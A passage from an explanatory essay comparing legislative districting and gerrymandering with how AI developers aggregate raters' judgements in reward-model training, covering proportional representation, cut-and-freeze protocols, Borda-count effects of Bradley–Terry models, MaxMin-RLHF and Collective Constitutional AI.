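
Averaging does not protect minorities either. A group with 10% of the weight in every average can still lose every yes-or-no decision. A gerrymander-proof rule also makes districts drawn to protect minorities useless, since they work only because grouping changes the result. Someone who believes that a permanent minority needs districts of its own should therefore want grouping to matter.

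### Proportional representation

Proportional representation is the familiar form of averaging. Each district elects a delegation with members from several parties, so the delegation reflects how the vote was divided, not only who won. Chambers argues that the ordinary average is the natural choice because it is the only quasi-arithmetic mean that allows two requirements to be met together. Each delegation should match its district's result, and its number of representatives should match the district's population.

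This would be completely gerrymander-proof if seats were divisible. They aren't, so district lines still have some effect, which shrinks as districts grow. Suppose two parties compete in districts of M seats, with equal turnout, and each party's share is rounded to the nearest whole seat. A party wins its kth seat in a district when its vote share passes (k − ½)/M. Its seat share can therefore exceed its vote share by at most

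1 / (2M),

in any one district and hence in the whole legislature. That is 50 percentage points with single-member districts, 10 with five-member districts and 5 with ten-member districts.

Ten points is still enough to reverse a close election. For example, a party could win 52% of the vote across 20 five-seat districts but only 43 of the 100 seats. This would happen if it got 69% in three districts, just short of the 70% it needs for a fourth seat, and 49% in the other 17, just short of a third seat. With 100 single-member districts, however, the worst map could leave it with five seats. A map-maker would also find it hard to keep a party just below a threshold in so many districts at once.

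The remedy also has drawbacks. A representative of a five-member district serves five times as many people as a representative of a single-member district, which weakens the local connection that defenders of districts value. With more than two parties, which parties govern often depends on negotiations after the election. Y's supporters could still lose every vote in the legislature, though they would lose to representatives of an actual majority of the voters.

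### Can someone else draw the lines?

Places that want to keep single-member districts can instead limit what the map-maker may do. One idea is to replace the map-maker with a formula, but Puppe and Tasnádi show in *Axiomatic districting* that a simple formula is not enough. They consider rules for choosing among maps when there are two parties and geography limits the possible districts. An anonymous rule of this kind must either use more information than the number of districts each party wins or violate consistency. Consistency requires that if a map is acceptable for a whole state, the part covering a suitable region is also acceptable for that region.

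More commonly, reformers turn to an independent commission, which draws the districts and takes some or all control away from the legislature. The people who draw the lines are then less likely to benefit from them, but this does not guarantee any particular division of seats.

Commissions differ considerably. *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (2024) classifies each state by who draws the map, who can veto it, whether courts review it and what happens in a stalemate. For example, Arizona has a nonpartisan commission and no veto, while California voters can reject their commission's map. The study attributes the benefits of reform to limits on partisan actors, so a commission whose map the legislature can freely replace would presumably accomplish much less.

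A commission's weakest point is that it depends on finding independent people and keeping them independent. Commissioners may have undetected party loyalties, and whoever selects them gains some of the power that the legislature has lost. Even a sincere commission has to choose a standard of fairness, as Michigan's did.

A commission also binds only its own state. If one party's states adopt commissions while the other party's states continue to gerrymander, the reforms can make the U.S. House less balanced. That was roughly the argument for replacing the California commission's map through Proposition 50. So a commission keeps control of the map only while voters believe this doesn't disadvantage their party too much.

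### Cut and freeze

Another approach keeps partisan map-makers but makes them compete. It borrows from the method of sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) examines an early version, in which an independent person divides the state in two and assigns a side to each party. Each party then draws the districts on its own side. This guarantees each party at least the average of its best and worst possible results on maps that respect the dividing line. But an independent person still has to choose that line, and each party gerrymanders its own side.

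*A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes* (Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, 2017) describes a game, "I-cut-you-freeze", that needs no independent person. One party draws a complete map. The other party makes one of its districts final, or "freezes" it, and redraws the rest. The first party then freezes one of the new districts and redraws what remains, and the parties keep alternating until every district is frozen. Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent chooses which of them to keep.

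In this example, X has 60% of the voters in a state with five districts, X draws first, and both parties play as well as possible. Like the main theorems, the example ignores geography, so either party can put any voter in any open district.

| Round | Party drawing | X's percentage in each open district | District the other party freezes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | X |
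| 2 | Y | 100, 47, 47, 47 | 100 | X |
| 3 | X | 70, 70, 0 | 0 | Y |
| 4 | Y | 100, 40 | 100 | X |
| 5 | X | 40 | 40 | Y |

X wins three seats and Y wins two, which happens to be exactly proportional. In round 2, Y tries to win three of the four open districts by packing X voters into the fourth. X freezes the packed district, which it wins anyway, and then redraws the three Y had hoped to win.

In general, a party with more than half of the voters wins more than half of the seats, apart from rounding when the number of seats is even. As the number of districts grows, the seat share of a party with a fraction α of the voters approaches

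2α² if α ≤ ½, and 1 − 2(1 − α)² if α > ½.

A party with 40% of the voters would win 32% of the seats. If that party drew the map alone, it could win 80%. The formula also satisfies partisan symmetry. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of the vote adds about two percentage points of seats, the bonus that the efficiency gap treats as ideal.

Moving first makes a small difference. In the five-district game, Y needs 40% of voters to be sure of a second seat if it draws first, but only a little over 37.5% if X draws first.

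Pegden and colleagues also proved a limit on packing, and this one holds even when districts must be connected. In a state with n districts, either party can ensure that no district contains more than a fraction 2/√n of any given group of people no larger than one district. That fraction is half for 16 districts and a third for 36. With four or fewer districts it is at least 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't show that a party can protect a group this way while winning its full number of seats.

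The seat guarantees are much less secure in a real state. If X's supporters outnumber Y's in every neighbourhood, X wins every district however the two parties play. Republicans were in Y's position in some Massachusetts elections. Pegden and colleagues think such extreme patterns are rare and expect the main advantages to survive in practice. *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (2024) reviews later research that used simulations to compare the game with a rival "bisection" protocol and began to account for geography by treating a state as a network.

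The example also shows that a fair division of seats between the parties can leave almost no competition within the districts. Three of the five final districts have only one party's voters, and the other two split 60 to 40. The theorems treat each party as a single player that wants as many seats as possible. If the players are instead incumbents who would rather keep their own seats safe, they may be willing to cooperate.

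### Define and combine

Maxwell Palmer, Benjamin Schneer and Kevin DeLuca proposed a shorter game, the define-combine procedure. If a state needs N districts, one party first divides it into 2N connected areas of equal population. The other party then combines neighbouring areas in pairs to form the districts. The game has only two moves, however many districts there are, so it would be easier to write into law than cut-and-freeze. It also limits both parties, because the first can't control the pairing and the second can't split an area.

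In the state with 60 X voters and 40 Y voters, suppose Y goes first and defines ten areas of ten people, with no geographic limits. Y can fill three areas entirely with its own voters and put at least one Y voter in each of the other seven. X does best to pair two of the full areas. The district containing the third full area then has at least 11 Y voters out of 20, so Y wins two of the five seats.

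If X goes first, however, it can put six X voters and four Y voters in every area. Every pair then has 12 X voters and 8 Y voters, so X wins all five seats no matter how Y pairs the areas. The procedure therefore can't guarantee a minority party any seats when the first party can mix voters evenly, and who goes first may matter a great deal.

Real neighbourhoods make such even mixing difficult. In simulations with actual geography and election results, Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca found that their procedure greatly reduced the advantage a party gets from controlling redistricting. This is encouraging for states where both parties have strongholds, but less so for a state like Massachusetts, where voters are already mixed much as X would want.

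A state that uses either game doesn't need to find independent people, but a party that already controls the map has little reason to play. It would give up a sure advantage now for protection it might need later, when the other party is in charge. Voters can force a change in procedure in states that allow ballot initiatives, although the legislature may try to repeal it, as Utah's did with Proposition 4.

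## Where do AI systems group people when they combine their values?

Developers of language models group people most clearly when they collect several people's judgements of the same answer and keep only the majority judgement. Most other steps in training pool people's judgements, but pooling can still give some people more weight than others or let a narrow majority decide the whole outcome.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer recruits raters, decides which questions and answers each of them sees, and may combine several judgements of the same item into one label before fitting the reward model. The raters usually have no vote on these choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) compares the formula that this training minimises to a hidden ballot box, because it turns conflicting judgements into one way of behaving.

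### Who judges, and how often

Recruiting raters determines whose judgements the developer can pool, though it doesn't group people. To measure how much the choice of raters matters, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. A model without safety filters answered questions about gender, and each person rated five of its answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias.

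Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.

The researchers then trained versions of seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. In each case, training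 on the stricter group's ratings produced the better score, perhaps because lenient ratings change a model less.

Demographic groups are only a rough substitute for value groups. Agreement about toxicity within each of these groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A developer that recruits equal numbers of men and women could therefore still miss a set of values that some men and some women share.

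It also matters how many judgements each person contributes. Everyone in this study rated five answers, but some systems let people contribute as often as they like. Suppose 60 people favour one kind of answer and 40 favour another. If the 40 each submit three judgements and the 60 each submit one, the minority wins by 120 to 60. Such a system isn't anonymous, even though it doesn't group people, because the result can change if frequent and occasional contributors exchange views.

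Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an extreme example. Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and in 2016 some of them taught it to produce obscenities. Baum describes its training as a "vote early and often" system, in which a vocal minority dominated because its members kept talking to the chatbot. The training in effect served as a way of choosing Tay's ethics, though there is no sign that Microsoft intended this.

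Baum suggests that giving each individual one vote might have produced better results. That would have reduced the influence of the most persistent users. But it would not have made the people who chose to talk to Tay representative, and it might not have been enough if most of them wanted Tay to misbehave.

### Majority labels work like districts

When several raters judge an item and the developer keeps only the majority's answer, the item works like a single-member district in which the raters are the voters and the label is the seat. A label that wins by two votes to one counts the same as a unanimous one.

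Suppose 60% of raters hold view X, the rest hold view Y, and the developer assigns three raters to each item at random. The chance that at least two of the three hold view X is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

so X wins 64.8% of the labels. With five raters per item, it would win 68.3%. This is a symmetric winner's bonus, like those that district elections can produce. With three raters per item and a nearly even split, each extra percentage point of support brings about 1.5 points of labels.

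Non-random assignment can have a much larger effect. The table shows three ways of assigning 300 judgements to 100 items, with 180 judgements from X's supporters and 120 from Y's.

| Assignment | Items by the views of their raters | Labels for X |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A mixture | about 65 |
| Best for Y | 60 items with one X and two Y; 40 items with three X | 40 |
| Best for X | 90 items with two X and one Y; 10 items with three Y | 90 |

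In the second row, the developer has packed some of X's supporters into 40 unanimous items and cracked the rest across 60 items that they lose by one vote, so view Y wins most of the labels with 40% of the judgements. If the developer kept every judgement instead, X would have 60% in all three rows and the assignment wouldn't matter.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer might assign items by language, expertise or working hours, which could also separate people with different values. If raters choose their own items, a committed minority could fill two of the three rater places on many items about the subject it cares most about.

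The comparison with elections is imperfect because items, unlike seats in a legislature, aren't interchangeable. A reward model mainly applies what it learns from an item to similar questions, so someone who wanted to influence a model's answers about abortion would need to win the items about abortion, which could be a small part of the data.

Ali and colleagues showed that handling raters' disagreements differently can change a model's behaviour. An average of 3.1 raters scored each of their 1,761 items on a five-point scale, and they gave different scores about 85% of the time. The researchers made five training sets from the same toxicity ratings and trained separate models on each.

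| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each item | −0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only items on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the pattern could have a simpler explanation, since some treatments leave much less data. If raters disagreed about 85% of the items, the last treatment kept only about 260 items. But averaging also reduces each item to one rating, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, probably because an average reflects how many raters disagreed and by how much, which a majority label does not.

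How the developer settles disagreements between raters may matter more than which of these groups it asks. The difference between keeping every rating and keeping only the majority's was 0.084, more than twice the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's.

We can't tell from these results which treatment is fairest. A model could become less toxic because the training gave extra weight to the people most sensitive to toxicity, and the experiments didn't test whether each value group had influence in proportion to its size. The scoring also relied on a language model, though its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

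A coarse rating scale loses similar information before the developer combines the ratings, because mild and strong disapproval get the same rating on a two-point scale. Training on the full five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when researchers converted the same ratings to three points and 0.198 when they converted them to yes or no.

### Fitting one reward model to everyone

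A developer that keeps every judgement still has to combine them when it fits the reward model. The usual method gives each answer a score, u, and assumes that a rater will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

This model, called the Bradley–Terry model, treats disagreement between raters as if everyone had the same preferences and sometimes chose at random. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters have different preferences and the reward model has no information about who made each comparison, the fitted scores rank the answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the answers it could face.

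Leaving out some technical details, the argument is short. Write p(a, b) for the share of raters who prefer a to b, and σ for the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted wins must match its actual wins:

Σ σ(u(a) − u(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over every answer b, and an answer counts as winning half of the time against itself. Suppose a has a higher score than another answer, c. Then every term on the left is larger for a than for c, so a must also have the higher total on the right. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the Borda counts.

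Borda count resists gerrymandering in one respect. The percentages it uses are ordinary averages, which stay the same however the raters are grouped, as long as each group is weighted by its size. But the result depends on which answers the raters compare. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins when all three answers are compared, but X wins if Z is left out.

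| | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest score even though 60% of the raters think X is the best answer. Without Z, X would win by 60 to 40. If Z is a slightly worse version of Y, adding it changes the winner without changing anyone's opinion of X and Y. An and Du list this sensitivity to near-copies, or clones, among the weaknesses that reward models inherit from Borda count.

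The developer decides which answers to compare, often by having a language model write them. If that model tends to write several versions of one kind of answer, the best of those versions gains an advantage. The developer can therefore change the result while every rater's opinions stay the same. This power is similar to gerrymandering, though it isn't gerrymandering in the strict sense because nobody has divided the raters into groups.

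Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. In the example, X's supporters could claim to prefer Z to Y. Y would then win only 40% of its comparisons on average, Z would win 50%, and X would come first with 60%.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to appear. When different raters see different pairs, grouping can return even if the developer pools every comparison. Suppose 60 raters rank the answers X, W, Y and 40 rank them Y, W, X, but nobody compares X with Y directly.

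| Pair | X's supporters | Y's supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against W | 4 | 16 | X wins 20% |
| Y against W | 56 | 24 | Y wins 30% |

The Bradley–Terry model compares X and Y through W, and it scores Y above X because Y did better against W. If all 100 raters had judged both pairs, X would have beaten W in 60% of comparisons and Y in only 40%. Whoever assigned the pairs in effect divided the raters into two groups.

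In real training, there are also far more possible answers than raters can compare, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. An and Du cite a warning by the researchers Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that theorems about elections may not apply directly to this setting, partly because the language model changes as developers collect more data. Borda count therefore describes what reward fitting does under ideal conditions, and is a reasonable first guess about what it does in practice.

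### Strong preferences and mixed instructions

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80% of users prefer answers that leave out the grants, the reward model will favour those answers.

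Suppose the 20% of students who are low-income each gain 10 points of benefit from the information, and the other 80% each lose 1. Including it would benefit students by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

This outcome doesn't violate partisan symmetry, because the low-income students would get their way if they were the majority. The objection is that a large group has imposed a serious burden on a smaller one for a slight convenience. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help, but the researchers acknowledge that it would also give people with extreme views more influence.

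A developer can also group raters by giving them different instructions. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and the other half record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

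| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Correctly identified the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model learned a compromise between two criteria without information about which one a rater had used. The cautious method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer and uses one near the bottom, so an answer that is very helpful but harmful scores badly. This nearly halved the failures on jailbreaks and slightly reduced accuracy. It also makes a low score on either criterion close to a veto, which makes sense for preventing serious harm but much less for questions of taste.

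Developers can use rules other than Borda count. An and Du review methods that make the voting rule explicit by changing the formula that training minimises. Some of these methods approximate rules that count how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. Those rules would choose X in the first example above. These methods let developers choose an aggregation rule deliberately, but developers still make the choice.

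### Averaging each person's preferences

A developer could instead model each person's preferences separately and then average the models. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies such a method, which other researchers had proposed for the Moral Machine. In that online project, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

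The method represents each person's preferences as a *vector*, a list of weights for features of the outcome, such as the number of people who would die. A person prefers the outcome with the higher weighted total. The car would use the average of everyone's vectors.

Feffer and colleagues simplified the problem to two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same vector. The angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. At 0 degrees the groups agree about every case, at 90 degrees about half, and at 180 degrees about none.

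Suppose the minority is a fraction α of the population and the angle between the groups is γ. If both vectors have the same length, the average vector lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin γ / (1 − α + α cos γ).

How often the minority gets its way also depends on the cases the car will face. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. The minority then prevails in a fraction φ/γ of disputes. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results.

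| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worse the more the groups disagree. When the groups' weight vectors point in nearly opposite directions, averaging them mostly shortens the larger group's vector without changing its direction. Only the direction affects the result, because doubling every weight wouldn't change which outcome has the higher total.

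The method meets the symmetry standard. When the groups are 90 degrees apart, a group with 70% of the population wins 74.2% of disputes, whichever group that is. The method isn't proportional, and the winner's bonus depends on how far apart the groups are. In a two-party district election, the same votes bring the same seats however different the parties' policies are.

These results assume that everyone reports their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also modeled reporting as a game, and found that the majority can always report preferences that make the average match its true ones. If a 30% minority's true vector is at 90 degrees to the majority's, the majority does this by reporting a vector 25.4 degrees further from the minority than its true one. The minority's best response is to keep reporting honestly, and it then loses every dispute.

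The same happens whenever the game has a stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could do better by changing its report. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists if and only if the angle is below about 154.6 degrees.

Members of a group can produce this result without coordinating, but Feffer and colleagues assume that the members know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Paid raters who see a few items each will rarely know either. The danger is greater when a system publishes its current values and lets people keep voting on them, or when a campaign tells its supporters how to answer.

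Other ways of combining the vectors have different problems. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate, but with two groups the majority would win every dispute even when everyone is honest. *Random dictatorship*, which follows one person chosen at random, gives a 30% minority its way 30% of the time and gives nobody a reason to lie. Critics say it leaves too much to chance, which is a serious objection when deciding whom a car should save.

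### From scores to behaviour

The last step can let a slim majority of raters determine the model's answer every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of raters who prefer different answers, one group slightly larger than the other. The reward model gives the larger group's answer a slightly higher score, so a language model trained only to maximise that score will always give that answer. A tiny change in the mix of raters could make it always give the other answer instead.

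They show that the same thing happens with Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat in direct comparisons. In both methods, the whole population acts as one district with a single seat. A group that is in the majority on every question wins every question, just as Democrats win every House seat in Massachusetts.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A parameter β controls how strong the penalty is. If the original model gives two answers equally often and the first has a score r higher than the second, the trained model ideally gives the first answer with probability

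1 / (1 + e^(−r/β)).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first answer. The Bradley–Terry model then sets r to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives that answer 98.3% of the time. If the developer had first replaced each item's three judgements with their majority label, the figures would be 64.8% and 99.8%. A setting that looks purely technical can therefore make a minority's preferred answer almost disappear.

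Kim and colleagues propose making proportionality an explicit goal. Their first condition requires each answer's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. A second condition limits how much a group can increase its favourite answer's probability by misreporting its preferences. Neither standard reward training nor Nash learning meets these conditions. Random dictatorship meets both perfectly, but a developer that has only pairwise comparisons can't always use it.

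For example, half of the raters in one population might rank three answers A, B, C, while the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half might rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair of answers. But nobody in the first population ranks B first, and nobody in the second ranks A first, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which answers deserve a share.

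Kim and colleagues therefore work out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose answer probabilities that suit them. Sometimes only one set of shares is possible. An answer's share of first choices can't be larger than its worst result in any comparison, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to all the others. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, the worst results were 60%, 40% and 0%. These add up to 100%, so they must be the actual shares, and a fully proportional model would answer X 60% of the time and Y 40%.

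This method has a practical advantage over training on demographic groups because it doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. But proportionality isn't always desirable. If 5% of raters prefer an answer that would help someone build a weapon, few people would want the model to give that answer to one user in twenty. Each user also sees only one answer at a time, so a mixture that is fair to the raters as a whole can look arbitrary to the person asking.

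## What does fair districting imply for the design of an AI social choice system?

Baum thinks designers of AI social choice systems should consider whether to divide people into groups, as legislative districts do, or to combine everyone's values at once, as a national popular vote does. He doesn't say which is better. In 2020, he pointed out that groups make gerrymandering possible, but that a strict rule of one vote per individual can let a majority override a minority's rights and interests. His example of grouping that protects a minority is the US Senate, where the Connecticut Compromise of 1787 gave every state two senators to protect the small states.

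A pooled average doesn't depend on how people are grouped, which is a reason to pool by default, although Baum doesn't draw this conclusion. But pooling can leave a 30% minority with nothing. A designer who wants to prevent that may have to group people on purpose, and then the choice of groups affects the result.

### Who decides which grouping is fair?

Letting people vote on how to combine their votes would be circular, and Baum extends this point to the ethics of manipulation. He uses "manipulation" for any action that changes the combined values in the actor's favour, which includes both campaigning for women's suffrage and killing one's opponents. A standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones can't come from the combined values, because the standard affects what those values turn out to be.

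He suggests three other grounds for calling a manipulation good. An existing social choice process, such as a democracy's laws, may support it. It may give the system a better specification of standing, measurement or aggregation. Or it may be good according to an ethical theory that doesn't depend on anyone's vote. Suppose a system gives standing to every living adult in an authoritarian country. Only the third ground then gives a reason to condemn killing opponents, because the country's laws don't come from a social choice process, and the killing doesn't make the system's rules any worse, since the dead have no standing.

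Baum lists partisan fairness under the second ground, alongside the principle of one person, one vote. If he is right, a designer has to defend partisan fairness by argument, as McGann and van der Hout tried to do for elections, and can't simply report that most people like it.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue that collecting people's judgements only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. One of their examples is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war.

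The designer of an AI social choice system could ask people for a verdict or ask them about the features that matter. Suppose three people agree that the system should remove a photo of a child only if it violates the child's dignity and has little historical value.

| | Violates dignity | Little historical value | Remove the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
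| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks each condition holds, but a majority also opposes removing the photo. Asking about the conditions and asking for a verdict on removal are both reasonable, so a designer who already wants to keep the photo can ask for the verdict. Seth Baum worries that designers could list all the ethically defensible options, work out which one would give them the result they want, and pick it.

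### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, group people in order to protect minorities. They first proved that a single reward model has to fit some groups badly. The mismatch between the single model and a group's own preferences is at least proportional to

ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the population giving feedback and ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of the other groups. The guaranteed mismatch is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

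The method has two stages. In the first, the developer chooses how many groups to use and starts with a reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices, refits each model to its group's choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the second stage, the developer trains the language model. Each round finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise it, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

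Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users and mixed their choices in different proportions to show how a single reward model affects a minority.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing, which would be right half of the time.

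They then trained language models and measured how often each one beat the original model by each group's standards. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A model trained with a single reward on the 10 to 1 mixture won 55.1% and 45.1%. This contrast probably overstates the method's effect, because the MaxMin model seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. A model given standard training on equal numbers is a fairer comparison, and it won 56.0% and 52.0%. On two other pairs of groups, MaxMin's advantage over that version was three points or less, which could be chance with only 50 test questions.

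*MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, describes MaxMin as respecting diverse preferences "without favoring specific groups". This is true only once someone has defined the groups. Suppose three equal-sized groups give two possible models the rewards below, and a merged group's reward is the average of its members' rewards.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Groups 2 and 3 merged | Lowest of three groups | Lowest after merging |
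|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Model Q | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

With three groups, MaxMin chooses model Q. If the developer merges groups 2 and 3, MaxMin chooses model P, the worst result for group 3. The merger has the same effect as cracking because it leaves group 3's members outvoted within a larger group.

In the experiments, the researchers set the algorithm to find two groups because they had created two, and it sorted every user correctly after four rounds. A developer with real users wouldn't know the right number of groups, or whether a right number existed.

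Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change the result of MaxMin, since the lowest reward stays the same. But MaxMin ignores group size, so a tiny group with extreme demands can steer training if the developer counts it separately.

The method also needs a common scale for the groups' rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so one group's model would fit the data equally well if ten points were added to every score. But that group would then look better off, and the training might stop protecting it. The developer's choice of how to line up the scales therefore helps determine which group counts as worst off.

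### Looking for agreement across groups

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a public process for writing a *constitution*, a list of principles that a developer trains a language model to follow. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the process on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. A sample of 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

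Polis placed each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and a clustering algorithm divided the map into two opinion groups. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k,

where p₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, and so on for k groups. This is group-informed consensus, which Huang and colleagues call group-aware consensus. They chose it to protect against the tyranny of the majority, since strong opposition in one group is enough to lower the score. They accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

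The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's across nine social dimensions, and it did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. These results suggest that public input needn't make a model worse, but they don't show that the process gave each value group a fair say.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the formula is much stricter. To reach the cut-off, a statement needs at least 72.3% agreement in each group, even if the other group is unanimous. The published group sizes are 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants, so they are only a rough guide. If the smaller group was about 35% of the total, 28% of its members, or about a tenth of all participants, could block a statement that everyone else accepted.

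How much power a group has depends on the clustering. In this example, the second group splits into two groups with identical opinions.

| | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Score with two groups | Score after group 2 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 50% | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| Statement B | 65% | 65% | 0.423 | 0.275 |

Statement A wins before the split and B wins after it, although nobody changed their vote. Group 2 prefers B, and the split counts its opinion twice. A US state would gain in the same way by dividing into two states with four senators between them. Baum notes that American parties have taken positions on statehood for the District of Columbia that match their interests, as they did earlier for Alaska and Hawaii.

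Moving the boundary between groups can also change the result, even if the number of groups stays the same. Suppose four blocs of equal size are divided into two groups. Statement C has 90% support in two blocs and 50% in the other two, while D has 68% in all four. If each group contains similar blocs, C scores 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) and loses to D, which scores 0.46 (0.68 × 0.68). If each group combines one bloc of each kind, the disagreement over C is hidden within the groups, so C has 70% support in both and wins with 0.49.

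Polis groups people by how they vote, which should reveal more disagreement than grouping them by age or sex. But the votes depend on which statements people are shown. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 to start the discussion, basing seven on principles in Anthropic's constitution, and decided which of the public's statements others could vote on. They think the initial statements made little difference to the final list. They also acknowledge that the process required many subjective decisions, and they published the votes and their code so that others could check their work.

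A developer could prevent the splitting problem by raising each group's acceptance rate to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. Dividing a group into identical halves would then change nothing. But this would remove much of the protection for small groups. Suppose everyone in a group with 90% of the population accepts a statement, while only 10% of the rest do. The statement scores 0.1 under the Polis formula and 0.79 under the weighted one, which is above the cut-off. The Polis formula ignores group size, which is why it protects small groups and also why a group gains by splitting.

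A developer could adapt the old *Gingles* conditions for minority districts, protecting a group separately only if there is evidence that its members share values and would regularly lose if everyone's judgements were pooled. This would make it harder to invent groups for advantage, though someone would still have to judge the evidence.

### Testing a design

An and Du propose using the axioms of social choice theory as an "audit vocabulary" for systems that learn how to combine preferences. Baum calls for a standard but doesn't describe a test. The tests below adapt tools used to judge district maps, and neither source proposes them in this form.

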